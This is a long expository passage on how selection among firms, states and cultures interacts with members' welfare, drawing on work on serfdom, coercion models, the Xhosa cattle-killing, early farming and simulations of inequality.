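The nineteenth-century dye industry shows how slowly a profitable practice can spread. British firms made the first synthetic dyes, as the management scholar Johann Peter Murmann described in 2003. But German firms persuaded their provincial governments to support university chemists, hired the chemists' students and set up the first industrial research laboratories, and by 1900 they dominated the world market. British and American firms and governments copied German methods on a large scale only after the Second World War. The case fits selection well, because the German firms grew long before others widely copied them. But the German firms had universities to supply chemists as well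 as their own laboratories, and a British firm that built a laboratory in 1880 might have found few people to work in it.

### How the territorial state won, and why Liechtenstein survives

States are far fewer than firms, and their rules can last for centuries. They also tend to build on their existing institutions. Currie and colleagues (2010) found that political organization in the Austronesian-speaking societies of Southeast Asia and the Pacific grew more complex one step at a time.

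In Europe around 1300, three new kinds of political organization were competing for the wealth of long-distance trade. Territorial states had a single highest authority and fixed borders. City-states had borders but often no clear internal hierarchy, and city-leagues, such as the Hanseatic League of northern trading towns, had neither. City-states and city-leagues did well at first, but by about 1650 they had lost to the territorial states. Spruyt (1994) sets out to explain why in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*.

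A king with authority over a whole territory could stop towns from enjoying common benefits without contributing to them. He could also gradually impose one coinage and one set of weights and measures. Trade became cheaper, and the state could afford more war. Such a king was also a better partner for foreigners, since his promises bound his subjects. Foreigners dealing with a league often could not tell whether its negotiators spoke for every town, and the league could not force the towns to comply with an agreement. Rulers of territorial states therefore preferred to deal with others like themselves. People in leagues and city-states eventually joined territorial states or copied them.

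Spruyt tries to avoid a mistake that is easy to make in such explanations: crediting the winning institution with low costs because it won, and then explaining its victory by those costs. He instead looks at the alternatives that people had at the time and at what they chose. He claims only that the territorial state beat the arrangements it faced, not that it was the best possible one.

In his account, kings, lords, clergy and merchants make the choices that matter. Most Europeans were peasants, and his argument doesn't depend on whether the winning form suited them. It also rests on a single contest between three kinds of organization on one continent, so luck could explain a good deal of the outcome.

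The survival of very small states is also hard to explain if selection eliminates weak states. Liechtenstein has had no army since 1868, and Tuvalu has about 10,000 people. Spruyt's argument about agreements suggests that such states survive because they have borders and governments that can bind their citizens, so larger states can make agreements with them much as they do with France. On this account, recognition favors a type of organization, and weak states of that type benefit along with strong ones.

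This reply preserves the explanation of what happened before 1650 but limits how selection can work among states today. If recognition now protects even the weakest states, bad rules seldom destroy a state. Conquest has eliminated hardly any recognized state since 1945, so selection has to work mostly through growth and copying. States may also copy rules for reasons that have little to do with success. A new government may set up a central bank because foreign lenders expect one, without asking whether countries with central banks do better.

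### Hanson's case that selection has become too weak

The economist Robin Hanson argues that weak selection on whole cultures is dangerous. In his account, the world of a few centuries ago had many small, poor and varied peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease kept destroying those with bad customs. Since then, trade, schools and mass media have merged them into a few large, similar cultures, and peace and wealth keep nearly all of these alive. Meanwhile, people revise their values faster than their ancestors did, and new technology keeps changing the conditions those values have to fit.

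Hanson calls the result cultural drift. Random change can make things worse on average, because a complicated arrangement that works can go wrong in many more ways than it can improve. A text that scribes keep altering and nobody corrects will deteriorate, even though no scribe intends it. Hanson thinks corporate cultures decay too, and that this is now the main way firms lose value. A decaying firm eventually loses its customers to a younger one, but a world with only a few cultures has no such supply of replacements. Hanson wants people to steer culture deliberately, and has some hope that an economy run by AI would escape the problem.

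The premises are plausible. Cultures have become fewer and more alike, and they rarely die. The evidence for random change is weaker. Hanson's main example is that birth rates have fallen below replacement in countries as different as South Korea, Italy and Brazil. Independent random changes would not all go the same way. Hanson can answer that these countries copy one another and now amount to one culture. But that leaves a single case, from which nobody can tell whether the cause was chance or something these countries share, such as contraception or longer schooling.

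Hanson calls a culture "worse" when it becomes less able to maintain and spread itself, which need not hurt the people in it. A woman who has two children instead of seven may well be healthier and freer, although her culture grows more slowly. If competition between cultures once kept a harmful custom common, weaker competition could benefit a culture's members, at least until the culture shrinks enough to harm them.

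### Rules that serve whoever can enforce them

Rules may look well designed because individuals designed them for their own advantage. In *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki argue that theorists of multilevel selection have said too little about what happens within groups, which has led researchers to treat selection between groups as the main source of design in culture. They propose that rules reflect people's relative power to enforce what they want. If landowners can punish laborers but laborers can't punish landowners, the rules will favor landowners. If nearly everyone owns something worth stealing and can join in punishing thieves, the group will forbid theft. That rule is good for the group, but it can arise without selection between groups.

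The theory explains both helpful and harmful rules by the same process, which works as fast as politics does, so a landowner doesn't have to wait 600 years for a rule to change. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, reviews the evidence and comes to a similar view. He accepts that cultural groups compete but doubts that people take on their group's norms without question, as some models of cultural group selection assume, since they seem to judge norms and reshape them where they can. A person's fate often depends on the group's, especially in conflicts with other groups, and in those cases selfish people will favor much the same rules as selection between groups would. Powers (2021), in *Cooperation in large-scale human societies*, similarly argues that as societies grew, people devised new rules of exchange and collective work that made cooperation worthwhile.

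Wilson and colleagues would reply that self-interested parts do not form a well-run whole unless selection acts on the whole. They note that many animal societies remain despotic after millions of years of evolution. But people, unlike other animals, can discuss a rule before adopting it and change it when it works badly, which gives them a way to form a well-run group without such selection. This works only as far as they can predict what a rule will do. Where a custom has useful effects that nobody foresaw or noticed, selection explains it better than self-interest does.

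Self-interest and selection between groups can both shape the same rule. Singh and colleagues accept that self-interested enforcement can speed up selection between groups or stifle it. A king may copy a richer neighbor's tax system because he wants the money, thereby spreading a successful institution. His nobles may block the same reform because they would have to pay. In both cases, people's interests determine which rules an organization tries, and competition can still determine which of these organizations grow.

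### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose that 40 of 100 mining companies forbid workers to leave while they owe the company money. Over twenty years, four companies with the rule close, and so do 16 without it. If no company had changed its policy, 36 of the 80 survivors, or 45 percent, would have the rule. But a researcher counts 48, or 60 percent, because twelve companies adopted it during the period. Differences in survival therefore account for five points of the 20-point rise, and adoption accounts for the other fifteen.

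Researchers can rarely watch a trait pass between groups outside a laboratory, so the Maine study treats the record of which groups adopted it as a reasonable substitute. Such a record shows that the rule spread, but explaining why requires knowing what happened before each adoption. If the twelve companies adopted the rule after neighbors that had it grew faster, they were probably imitating success, which is a form of selection between organizations. If they adopted it after a new law let them have runaways arrested, regardless of how their neighbors were doing, self-interest explains it better.

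A change in power gives a sharper test. Suppose the workers in some of the mines form a strong union. If the self-interest theory is right, the rule should disappear in those mines even if it was profitable. If selection was keeping the rule common, the mines that dropped it should then lose ground to the others. If both happen, both theories are partly right. If the rule disappears and those mines do as well as before, competition was not keeping it in place.

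Chance is harder to rule out. In the example, 10 percent of the companies with the rule closed, compared with 27 percent of those without it. If the rule made no difference, a gap that large would still appear about one time in twenty. If the changes were random, the rule should also have no consistent link to growth or to who holds power, and companies should drop it about as readily as they adopt it. A hundred companies are barely enough for such a comparison, and there are usually far fewer states to compare.

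If Hanson is right that weak selection lets culture decay, practices should hold up better where failing organizations close than where they survive. One could test this by comparing schools that have to attract pupils with schools that are guaranteed them. The test would have to measure something like what the pupils can do ten years later, because enrollment would only show which schools were good at attracting pupils.

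## What ties an organization's success to its members' welfare

A school that has to attract pupils can lose them by teaching badly. In human organizations, this kind of feedback, whose strength is k in the earlier model, has several sources. An organization may need its members' effort. Members may be able to leave, or to refuse what their rulers ask of them. A group that kills its members may disappear with them. Any of these sources can fail, and rulers can deliberately weaken some of them.

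### The need for effort

Mistreating workers can be profitable even if it makes them less productive. Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, compared what a slave owner would gain and lose by freeing his workers. Suppose a free worker produces goods worth 100 a year and earns a wage of 60, while a slave produces 70 and costs 20 to keep. Freeing the slave would raise output by 30 but costs by 40, so an owner who cared only about profit wouldn't do it. Better tools don't reliably make freeing workers profitable, because they can raise a free worker's wage as well as his output. The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibers from the seeds, greatly increased the profits of slavery.

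Force can even make people work harder. In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) model an employer who can threaten a worker as well as pay him. The worker's outside option, ū, is what he could get elsewhere. The employer chooses an amount of coercion, g, which can mean armed guards, courts that favor the employer, or the confiscation of identity papers. A worker who turns the job down suffers g before he gets away, so he ends up with ū − g, and the employer has to offer him only that much. Each unit of coercion therefore lowers the worker's welfare by one unit, even if nobody carries out the threat.

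The employer can't observe effort directly, so he pays a bonus only when the work succeeds. The probability of success, a, rises with effort. An extra unit of coercion lets him cut the bonus by one unit, which saves him a on average. He adds coercion until one more unit would cost him more than a. An employer who wants the work to succeed 80 percent of the time therefore saves twice as much from each extra unit of coercion as one who accepts 40 percent.

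In this model, workers who are treated more harshly work harder, and a worker is worse off with a more productive employer. Coercion always lowers the combined welfare of worker and employer, because it uses up resources to take from the worker and give to the employer. The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman found that slaves in the American South were highly productive, and they argued that slavery may have been economically efficient. The model explains the high productivity without implying that slavery was efficient.

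An organization's need for its members' effort protects them best when an overseer can't easily check their work. *Was Domar Right?* (Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards, 2021) reports that landlords in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, used forced labor for unskilled tasks that were easy to monitor and hired servants and laborers for tasks that needed care or skill. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest another reason coercion suits unskilled work. A worker who becomes more valuable to a coercive employer can expect more coercion, so he has little reason to learn that employer's trade.

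### The possibility of leaving

Being able to leave may protect members even if they never complain, because a ruler who takes too much will have fewer people to take from. Powers and Lehmann (2014), in *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership*, simulated how this protection might work or break down. They wanted to explain why people in fairly equal groups accepted leaders who kept much of what the group produced, when no leader had soldiers to force them.

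The simulation has 50 patches of land, each able to support about 20 people at first. Children usually inherit their parents' preference for having a leader or living without one. On each patch, a random draw makes one of the people who want a leader into the leader. Those with a leader and those without then try separately to produce a surplus, for example by digging an irrigation canal. Their chance of success is

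e^(−gn)

where n is the number of people and g now stands for how quickly coordination breaks down as a group grows. In the main runs, g is 0.1 without a leader and 0.01 with one. Twenty people then succeed 14 percent of the time without a leader and 82 percent of the time with one. Eighty people with a leader still succeed 45 percent of the time, but without one they almost never do.

The leader keeps part of the surplus to raise more children, and the rest allows the group to grow. A rough calculation shows why people would follow even a greedy leader. In a group of twenty, followers receive more on average than they would without a leader, as long as the leader keeps less than about 83 percent of the surplus. If leaderless groups coordinate nearly as well as those with leaders, with g at 0.02, that limit drops to 18 percent. In the simulation, the preference for leaders spreads in the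 first case but not in the second. Followers are better off here only in the sense that they have more surviving children.

Followers' children also inherit a limit on how much they will let the leader take. If the leader takes more, they leave for another patch, and some die on the way. When leaving is safe, followers with low limits do best. Greedy leaders lose these followers and their groups produce less, so leaders who share most of the surplus become common. When one in five of those who leave dies, followers do better by tolerating more, and leaders keep more. In the earlier model's terms, k falls as leaving becomes more dangerous.

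At first, people can also escape a bad leader by living without one, but the success of groups with leaders gradually removes that choice. These groups grow to about 80 people, up from about 40, and crowd out leaderless people on the same land. In runs where a surplus adds little to the population, leaderless people return and hierarchy collapses. So a practice can benefit the members who adopt it but leave their descendants unable to give it up. It is uncertain whether this happened in early farming societies. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm commented, in Archaeology's *Model Suggests Benefits of Hierarchical Cultures* (2014), that researchers have good descriptions of societies before and after the change but none of the change itself.

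People who leave also need somewhere to go. In sixteenth-century Russia, great landowners lured peasants from smaller estates with privileges and protection, so competition between estates helped the peasants. But in Bohemia, the state required landlords to return one another's runaways. A serf needed his landlord's consent even to move to another village on the same estate. His neighbors had reason to report him if he left without it, because they would have to do his share of the forced labor.

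### Refusal, revolt and the vote

People who can't leave a group may still be able to resist domination within it. Mobile hunter-gatherers typically live in bands of 20 to 30 people and make important decisions by consensus. According to *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, they use ridicule, shunning, exile and execution to restrain anyone who tries to dominate the others. Apes sometimes form alliances against a dominant animal, but these are usually small and brief. *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* presents a model in which greater intelligence helps people keep track of conflicts and build larger alliances. Powers and Lehmann add that spears and other projectile weapons probably made it easier for a group to overcome one strong individual.

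Followers' ability to refuse a leader and their ability to leave can partly substitute for each other. Powers and Lehmann also varied how much a leader could gain from the surplus, which they treat as a measure of how weakly followers can resist. When resistance was weaker, leaders kept more of the surplus, even when it was equally hard to leave.

Refusal becomes harder to organize as groups grow. Everyone gains if a tyrant falls, but whoever confronts him first takes most of the risk, so each person may wait for someone else. Rulers can also gain control of things that no hunter could. *Modelling transitions between egalitarian, dynamic leader and absolutist power structures* (Bryden, Silverman and Powers, 2022) points to food stores and weapons that let one person control large quantities of resources.

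Serf revolts often failed. *Contagious coercion* (Raster, 2023) describes how Estonian serfs rebelled in 1558 because their Baltic German landlords had not protected them from a Russian invasion. The rebels lost, and the Swedish crown, which took over the north of the country, confirmed the landlords' privileges. Bohemian landlords put down a general uprising in 1680 with the state's help and increased their serfs' burdens in the following century. The serfs on an estate might have been able to overpower their own landlord, but he could call on outside forces.

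Voting makes refusal much easier, because people can remove a ruler without risking their lives. Powers told Live Science's *Origins of Hierarchy* that this is why leaders rarely become despots in democracies. But a vote protects people only against harms they recognize, and some of the worst harms come from members' own beliefs.

### When a belief kills the people who hold it

Epidemiologists describe a trade-off between how deadly a disease is and how well it spreads. The number of people a patient infects is the number infected per day times the number of days the patient is infectious. Suppose a mild strain infects 0.2 people a day for ten days, or two people. A harsher strain multiplies faster in the body and infects 0.5 people a day, but it kills the patient after five days, so it infects 2.5. The deadliest strain infects 0.8 people a day for only two days, or 1.6 people. The middle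 strain spreads best, although it is deadlier than the mild one. The trade-off therefore limits how deadly a disease can become without making it harmless.

The limit applies only if the victims are also the ones who spread the disease. A virus that lives mainly in one species can be very deadly to another it rarely infects, since deaths in the second species hardly slow its spread. In *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit applies the same reasoning to culture, partly out of concern about ideas that may one day spread among AI systems. He argues that a creed that destroys its believers leaves nobody to pass it on, so the worst creeds that last tend to harm outsiders. His example of a creed too harmful to its own believers to last comes from the Xhosa of southern Africa.

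In April 1856 a teenage girl named Nongqawuse began to prophesy that the dead would rise and bring healthy cattle if the Xhosa killed their herds, destroyed their grain and stopped planting. By May 1857 about 85 percent of Xhosa men had obeyed. They killed some 400,000 cattle, and 40,000 people starved, according to *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1987). At least another 40,000 left home to look for food, and 29,142 had registered for work in the British-ruled Cape Colony by the end of 1857.

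These are estimates from the time. The cattle figure comes from an official's letter of January 1857, four months before the killing ended, and the death toll comes from a newspaper and a bishop, though Peires's own estimates agree with both. The Daily Dispatch's *Disease and dispossession the catalyst behind great cattle killing* (2026) gives 300,000 to 400,000 cattle and the same death toll.

The prophecy reached people who were already suffering. The Xhosa had lost a war with the British in 1853, and many had lost their land. Lungsickness, a cattle disease that arrived on a ship from Europe the same year, then killed as many as 100,000 of their animals. One chief, Phatho, lost 2,400 of his 2,500 cattle. The disease was an exception to the simple trade-off. It could kill whole herds and still spread, because infected animals could look healthy for months while they mixed with others.

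Peires (1986), in *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, concludes that the cattle-killing would not have happened without lungsickness, but that the disease alone can't explain it. The chief Anta, whose herds stayed healthy, refused to take part. Feni, another chief, refused until April 1857 and began to slaughter when the disease reached his cattle, although several dates predicted for the resurrection had already passed. But the Mfengu, allies of the Cape Colony, reported losing 90 percent or more of their cattle to the disease, and almost none of them joined in.

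Some writers now describe the slaughter as disease control. The historian JJ Klaas argues in eNCA's *Colonial narratives* that the Xhosa were trying to stop the sickness, and Daily Maverick (2025) makes a similar case. Some evidence supports this. Many people slaughtered cattle for fear of the disease before Nongqawuse spoke, and King Sarhili at first kept his grain and seems to have killed only animals from infected herds. But disease control doesn't explain why people later destroyed their grain and quit planting, since neither would have stopped a cattle disease.

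Kulveit writes that the belief died with the community it destroyed, but most believers probably lived to see the prophecy fail. A reader of his essay objected that the Xhosa now number more than nine million and are South Africa's second-largest ethnic group, and the historical figures support the objection even for the 1850s. Peires estimates that about 80 percent of the Xhosa were dead or homeless by May 1857. If that was about 80,000 people, the population had been roughly 100,000, and some 60,000 survived. Nongqawuse had set a date in August 1856 and kept the movement going through further disappointments in November, January and February, partly by blaming people who had kept their cattle. After May nobody could believe the prophecy any longer, and a harmless prophecy with a set date would have failed in the same way.

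The comparison with disease fits the kingdom better than the belief. The Xhosa had resisted colonial expansion for almost eighty years, but after the cattle-killing the Cape government gave nearly all their remaining land to white settlers and its own black clients. The practice that ruined the people also ruined their state's ability to compete. But this feedback came too late for those who starved, and the ability to refuse didn't help those who believed, since, as Kulveit observes, the Xhosa would have voted to kill the cattle.

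Deaths from a harmful practice also limit it only if the people who pass it on are among the victims. Most of the Xhosa who killed their cattle owned and depended on them. Serfdom was different, because landlords and their heirs kept it going while the serfs were harmed. A landlord could teach his son to work the peasants harder, and the practice would continue however many of them died, as long as the estate stayed profitable.

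### Scarce workers and serfdom

Domar argued that a shortage of labor can lead to serfdom, even though it makes workers more valuable. Where good land is free for the taking, a farmhand can work his own plot and keep everything he grows. A landowner would have to pay him that much to keep him, which would leave the landowner nothing to live on. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together, though any two of them can. Where land is free, landowners who want to live off their estates therefore have to stop the peasants from leaving.

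Russia was his main example. From the late fifteenth century the state gave estates to men in return for military service. After 1552, conquests along the Volga opened up better land, and so many peasants moved there that the center of the country lost much of its population. Russian peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. Well into the nineteenth century, a landowner's standing depended more on how many male peasants he owned than on how much land he had.

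Domar's reasoning also suggests that serfdom can end because free workers have become poor. As the population grows and land runs short, their wages fall until they barely cover food, and owning people no longer saves an employer much. Freedom and income are both part of members' welfare, but they can move in opposite directions.

The Black Death of 1346–53 made workers scarce throughout Europe. Serfdom then declined in the west, while in much of the east landlords eventually imposed it or made it harsher. Domar admitted that his hypothesis couldn't explain England. He suggested that English landowners failed to unite because those who had lost most of their peasants wanted to attract peasants from other estates. The historian Michael Postan had argued that scarcity itself freed the serfs, because they could find vacant farms and work in towns. In 1976 Robert Brenner objected that the same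 shortage could not explain opposite results, and argued that the outcome depended on the struggle between classes.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky show how a labor shortage can either increase or reduce coercion. With fewer workers, farms produce less and prices rise, so each worker's effort is worth more and employers gain more from coercion. But town wages also rise, which improves the worker's outside option. Coercion increases if scarcity adds more to the value of what a worker can produce than to his outside option. For example, if the value rises from 100 to 120 and the outside option from 40 to 50, the gap widens from 60 to 70 and coercion increases. If the outside option rises to 70 instead, the gap narrows to 50 and coercion declines. On this view, serfdom weakened in western Europe because its towns were larger, more numerous and freer.

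Coercion can also reinforce itself. A runaway may end up with another coercive employer, so each landlord's threats make escape less attractive for workers on other estates. As coercion spreads, k falls, and the next landlord loses less by adopting it.

Two studies have tested the effect of labor scarcity within a single society. Raster collected records of the labor that Estonian serfs owed before and after three plagues. The plague of 1710–12 killed an estimated 57 percent of the population, but losses on individual manors ranged from nobody to everyone. Within a county, none of the local conditions he examined predicted where people died, so he could compare manors almost as if the deaths were random. After each plague, serfs owed more labor on manors that had lost more people. For the last plague, a one standard deviation larger labor shortage was associated with about 8 percent more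 labor for the same amount of land. A second method, based on recorded deaths, gave a less precise estimate of about 20 percent.

Estonian serfs had few alternatives because landlords helped one another recover runaways and largely controlled who could enter the towns. After the abolition of serfdom in 1816–19, Estonians could move if they registered with the police, although landlords still demanded labor as rent. Those who moved chose manors that demanded less. For a typical household, the difference was between half a day and a little over a day of work a week. The freedom to leave helped, but it didn't make up for having no land. Landlords evicted many peasants, and historians generally think living standards fell in the decades after abolition.

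Klein and colleagues compared Bohemian villages under the same laws in 1757. Serfs owed more forced labor where there was more land per worker. The effect was moderate in hours of human work and much larger when the researchers included the work of the serfs' animals. Together with the Estonian results, this is good evidence that labor scarcity increases coercion where landlords already have the power to coerce. Labor scarcity can't explain why landlords in the west lost that power, or why some states restored it. Denmark, for example, reintroduced serfdom in 1733 to stop farmhands from moving, as Jensen, Radu and colleagues describe in *The Introduction of Serfdom and Labor Markets*.

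### Need, exit and refusal together

These cases fit the earlier model if k has two parts. Let v be what an organization would lose if its members withdrew all their work. Let s be the share that they withdraw when their welfare falls by one unit, whether by leaving, striking or working slowly. Then

k = v × s

In the earlier example, a harmful trait spread if k was below 0.75. If v is 1 and s is 0.8, k is 0.8 and the trait declines. A plague that doubles the value of labor raises k to 1.6, which protects the members even better, much as in western Europe. But landlords then have twice as much to gain from stopping people from withdrawing their work. If they get laws passed against leaving and s falls to 0.2, k drops to 0.4 and the trait spreads, as forced labor did in Estonia.

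An organization's success therefore depends strongly on its members' welfare when it badly needs work that overseers can't easily check and its members can move to rivals who want them. Refusal can take the place of leaving when members can act together and their rulers can't bring in force from outside. An organization that needs its workers, but whose workers can neither leave nor refuse, has reason to protect little more than their ability to keep working. Russian landlords, for example, left their serfs enough time and land to feed themselves and raise children, but took away their freedom and often half or more of their labor.

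A rule against leaving also lowers k for every other harm. Once Bohemian serfs couldn't move without permission, their landlords could raise labor dues and interfere in their economic and family lives with less fear of losing them. Such a rule may spread because it is itself profitable, and landlords can then adopt other harmful practices with little loss.

If an organization hardly needs its members, v is close to zero, and even complete freedom to leave or strike gives them little influence over it. But rebels can destroy far more than their work is worth, so the threat of revolt can protect people whose labor nobody wants, though only if they have a real chance of winning.

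## Farming, rank and the first states

Our species is about 300,000 years old, and most anthropologists and archaeologists think that people probably did not inherit rank for most of that time, according to Smith, Smith and Codding (2023) in *Toward an evolutionary ecology of (in)equality*. Foragers differed in skill and influence, but they did not pass these advantages on through titles or laws. Signs of lasting rank, such as rich graves beside poor ones, are rare before about 11,000 years ago. In the past few thousand years, societies with inherited rank have replaced nearly all the others. Farming, which began in the Middle East about 12,000 years ago, spread over much of the same period. Inherited rank and farming may have spread because they improved people's lives, but they could also have spread while leaving most people worse off.

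### What the skeletons show

Adult height depends partly on childhood diet and illness, so archaeologists use the length of the long bones as a rough record of childhood health. Earlier studies, reviewed in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022), found that early farmers in western Europe and the eastern Mediterranean were about 10 centimeters shorter than the foragers before them. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* (Wells, Pomeroy and Stock, 2021) gives the usual explanation, which is that farmers ate a narrower range of foods, ran a greater risk of famine and were exposed to more infections in permanent settlements.

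Genes may also explain part of the fall in height. They account for about 80 percent of the variation in height within many modern populations, and migrants often brought farming to new parts of Europe. If the migrants were genetically shorter, average height would have fallen even if children had stayed as healthy as before. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* estimates height from ancient DNA alone and reports that genetically predicted height fell sharply when farming arrived.

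Marciniak and colleagues studied 167 prehistoric Europeans whose remains included both measurable bones and usable DNA. For each person, they added up the known effects of gene variants on height, used the total to predict how tall the person should have been, and compared that prediction with the height estimated from the bones. Relative to these predictions, people of the Neolithic, the period when farming spread, were 3.8 centimeters shorter than people who lived before it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 25.

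The finding is fragile. The gene scores explained only 8 percent of the variation in height, so they may have missed genetic differences between foragers and farmers. When the researchers also adjusted for overall ancestry, the difference shrank to 2.8 centimeters, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in eight. That adjustment partly counts the same genes twice, so it may hide a real effect. Only 23 of the 167 people lived before farming. In 2019 Cox and colleagues had used much larger samples, with bones and DNA mostly from different people, and found little change in either actual height or height predicted from genes between Europe's last foragers and its first farmers.

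The drop in height also does not coincide neatly with the start of farming. In *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions*, Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues (2023) measured 3,507 skeletons from seven regions and found that people in several of them had been getting shorter long before they farmed. In the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, men's height fell between about 20,000 and 9,000 years ago and then held steady for 6,000 years. Height was also mostly stable in China but declined in South Asia. Stock and colleagues point out that people in the Levant and China domesticated local species and kept hunting and gathering for thousands of years, so they never switched abruptly to a diet of crops.

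In central and northern Europe, people grew taller after farming arrived. Stock and colleagues credit milk, because adults' ability to digest it was spreading there in the same era. But the strongest selection for that ability came less than 3,000 years ago, when northern European men were already at their tallest. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, describe the change in central and southeastern Europe as stunted growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

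Body size fell most in southern Europe, according to data that Uzoigwe (2026) discusses in *D-termining factors influencing phenotypic evolution in prehistoric Europe*. Uzoigwe suggests that farmers' food contained too little vitamin D, which children need for bone growth. But skin makes vitamin D in sunlight, so a shortage in food might be expected to harm people in the sunny south least. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* finds that even in the south, the changes in growth and diet stretched over thousands of years before and after farming arrived.

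Marks of illness on bones and teeth are no clearer as evidence. Of the Neolithic skeletons that Marciniak and colleagues could check fully, 14 of 18 had at least one mark of childhood stress, but so did 12 of 13 from the Bronze Age, when people had become taller again. The marks probably mean something, since Anderson, Blackwell and colleagues (2025), in *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers*, found that they predict signs of immune function in adults. However, a child who dies quickly leaves unmarked bones, so a marked skeleton can also belong to someone tough enough to survive.

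Ancient DNA provides separate evidence about disease. *Natural Selection of a Virus-Protective FUT2 Variant Following the Transition to Agriculture* reports that a gene variant that protects against some viruses was almost absent in Europe before 8,000 years ago and made up 37 percent of copies of the gene 2,000 years later. One would expect such a rise if farmers died of viral infections more often than foragers had. Farming may also have meant more work. Among the Agta of the Philippines, who both forage and farm, those who farm more have less leisure, according to *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health*.

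Overall, the evidence supports a modest loss of health in parts of Europe, but not the common claim that farming made people less healthy everywhere. There is also little sign that the first farmers were healthier than foragers, so better health is a poor explanation for the spread of farming.

Farming could spread without any gain in health because it let populations grow faster. In *The Spread of Inequality* (2011), Rogers, Deshpande and Feldman cite estimates that recent foraging populations grow by up to 1 percent a year and small-scale farming populations by more than 2 percent. A population doubles in 139 years at 0.5 percent growth and in 35 years at 2 percent. No population can keep up the higher rate for long, but farmers would fill new land much sooner than foragers. In *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* (2020), Wells and Stock argue that farming changed how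 human bodies divided energy among growth, reproduction and defense against disease. A woman who was shorter and more often ill than her foraging ancestors could still have raised more children. Once those children had filled the land, their descendants could not go back to foraging, because wild food would have fed only some of them.

### Farming without rank, and rank without farming

Farming and rank did not always spread together, so farming can't be the whole explanation for rank. The communities that brought farming to central Europe 8,000 years ago show no sign of social classes, as Machado (2024) reports in *Study concludes that Central Europe's first farmers lived in equality*. At Göbekli Tepe in Turkey and Hayonim Cave in Israel, by contrast, people used possessions to set themselves apart from one another well before they grew improved wheat, according to Crenson (2012) in *Rich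 caveman, poor caveman*.

Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that people inherited a tendency to dominate from their ape ancestors, so foragers stayed equal only by constantly restraining would-be rulers. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, for example, people belittled even a splendid kill to keep the hunter from becoming arrogant. After a man called /Twi had killed several people, the men ambushed him and shot him with poisoned arrows. Once he was dead, women and men stabbed the body with spears so that everyone shared the responsibility.

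Other researchers think foragers stayed equal because hunting is unreliable and sharing protects everyone against a run of bad luck. Smith and colleagues mention both this explanation and Boehm's. If Boehm is right, equality should last as long as people can combine against a bully, but if sharing was mainly insurance, it should fade once families can store enough food to look after themselves. Smith and colleagues also point to the steadier climate of the past 11,000 years or so, which made the best land dependable and therefore worth defending. Its owners could let others use it in return for work.

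### A simulation in which unequal societies spread

Rogers and colleagues asked why unequal societies displaced equal ones. They suspected that inequality spread because it repeatedly destabilized societies, which drove people to settle elsewhere.

Each site in the simulation holds one society. Undepleted land yields 20,000 units of food a year, enough to feed 500 people at the 40 units each person needs. Births and deaths depend on how much food each person gets. In an equal society, everyone gets the same amount. An unequal society has five classes of equal size. The top class receives between two and ten times as much per person as the bottom one, and the upper classes take their food first when there isn't enough.

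Rogers and colleagues simulated 100 populations for 2,000 years at each of ten levels of inequality, from none to a tenfold gap. In a constant environment, equal populations grew too large, crashed and eventually settled at a steady size, but unequal populations never settled. Their upper classes stayed well fed and kept having children as food ran out, so scarcity did not slow population growth in time. Unequal populations died out more often and had more crashes, defined as unbroken declines of at least a quarter of the population. So many of the poor died that these populations were smaller and left the land less depleted than equal ones did, although the researchers had expected a greedy upper class to strip it.

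When good and bad years alternated, the result reversed. Equal societies soon died out, and unequal ones were more likely to survive. A simplified example shows why. Suppose that 500 people in five equal classes have no reserves, a bad year cuts the food from 40 units per person to about 27, and nobody can live on fewer than 30. If they share the food equally, everyone dies. If the three upper classes still take 40 units per person, those 300 people live. The fourth class gets about 13 units each and the bottom class gets nothing, so both die. In the actual simulation, the risk of death rises gradually as food gets scarcer, but the deaths still fall on the lower classes.

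In a last set of trials, five equal and five unequal societies started among 90 empty sites, and up to 65 people could leave a society in difficulty for an empty site. The researchers tested three triggers for migration: a falling population, too little food per person and depleted land. With each trigger, unequal societies sent out migrants more often and filled the empty land faster, whether or not harvests varied. Once the land was full, unequal societies lost sites more often than equal ones in a constant environment, but less often in a variable one.

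In a constant environment, unequal societies had fewer members than equal ones but founded more offshoots. Rank was clearly harmful there, since a poor family would have done better in an equal society on the same land. Rank is harder to call harmful in a variable environment, because an equal society might have died out, including that family.

The result depends on the simulation moving people between classes every year to keep each class at a fifth of the population. When Rogers and colleagues left this step out, the lower classes died off one by one until only one class remained, and the population then stabilized like an equal one. They compare the step to a custom in which the eldest son inherits and his brothers sink into a lower class. The bottom class lasts because people keep falling into it, much as the Dutch East India Company's crews lasted because new recruits replaced the dead.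 The simulated poor also produce nothing, so the rich lose no labor when the poor starve, as real landlords would have.

The simulation also leaves out conflict. Rogers and colleagues expect that conquest would have helped unequal societies keep expanding after the empty land ran out. But in a constant environment, equal societies had more people, which is an advantage in a fight.

The simulation also starts with rank already in place. *Setting the Stage for Inequality* (Dennehy, 2013) builds on a replication that drops this assumption. Members start with different skills, and groups stay equal by punishing selfish individuals, much as Boehm described. If the punishment lapses, a group can become unequal, though it does not necessarily develop classes. The original simulation may therefore help explain how rank spread, but it can't explain how it began.

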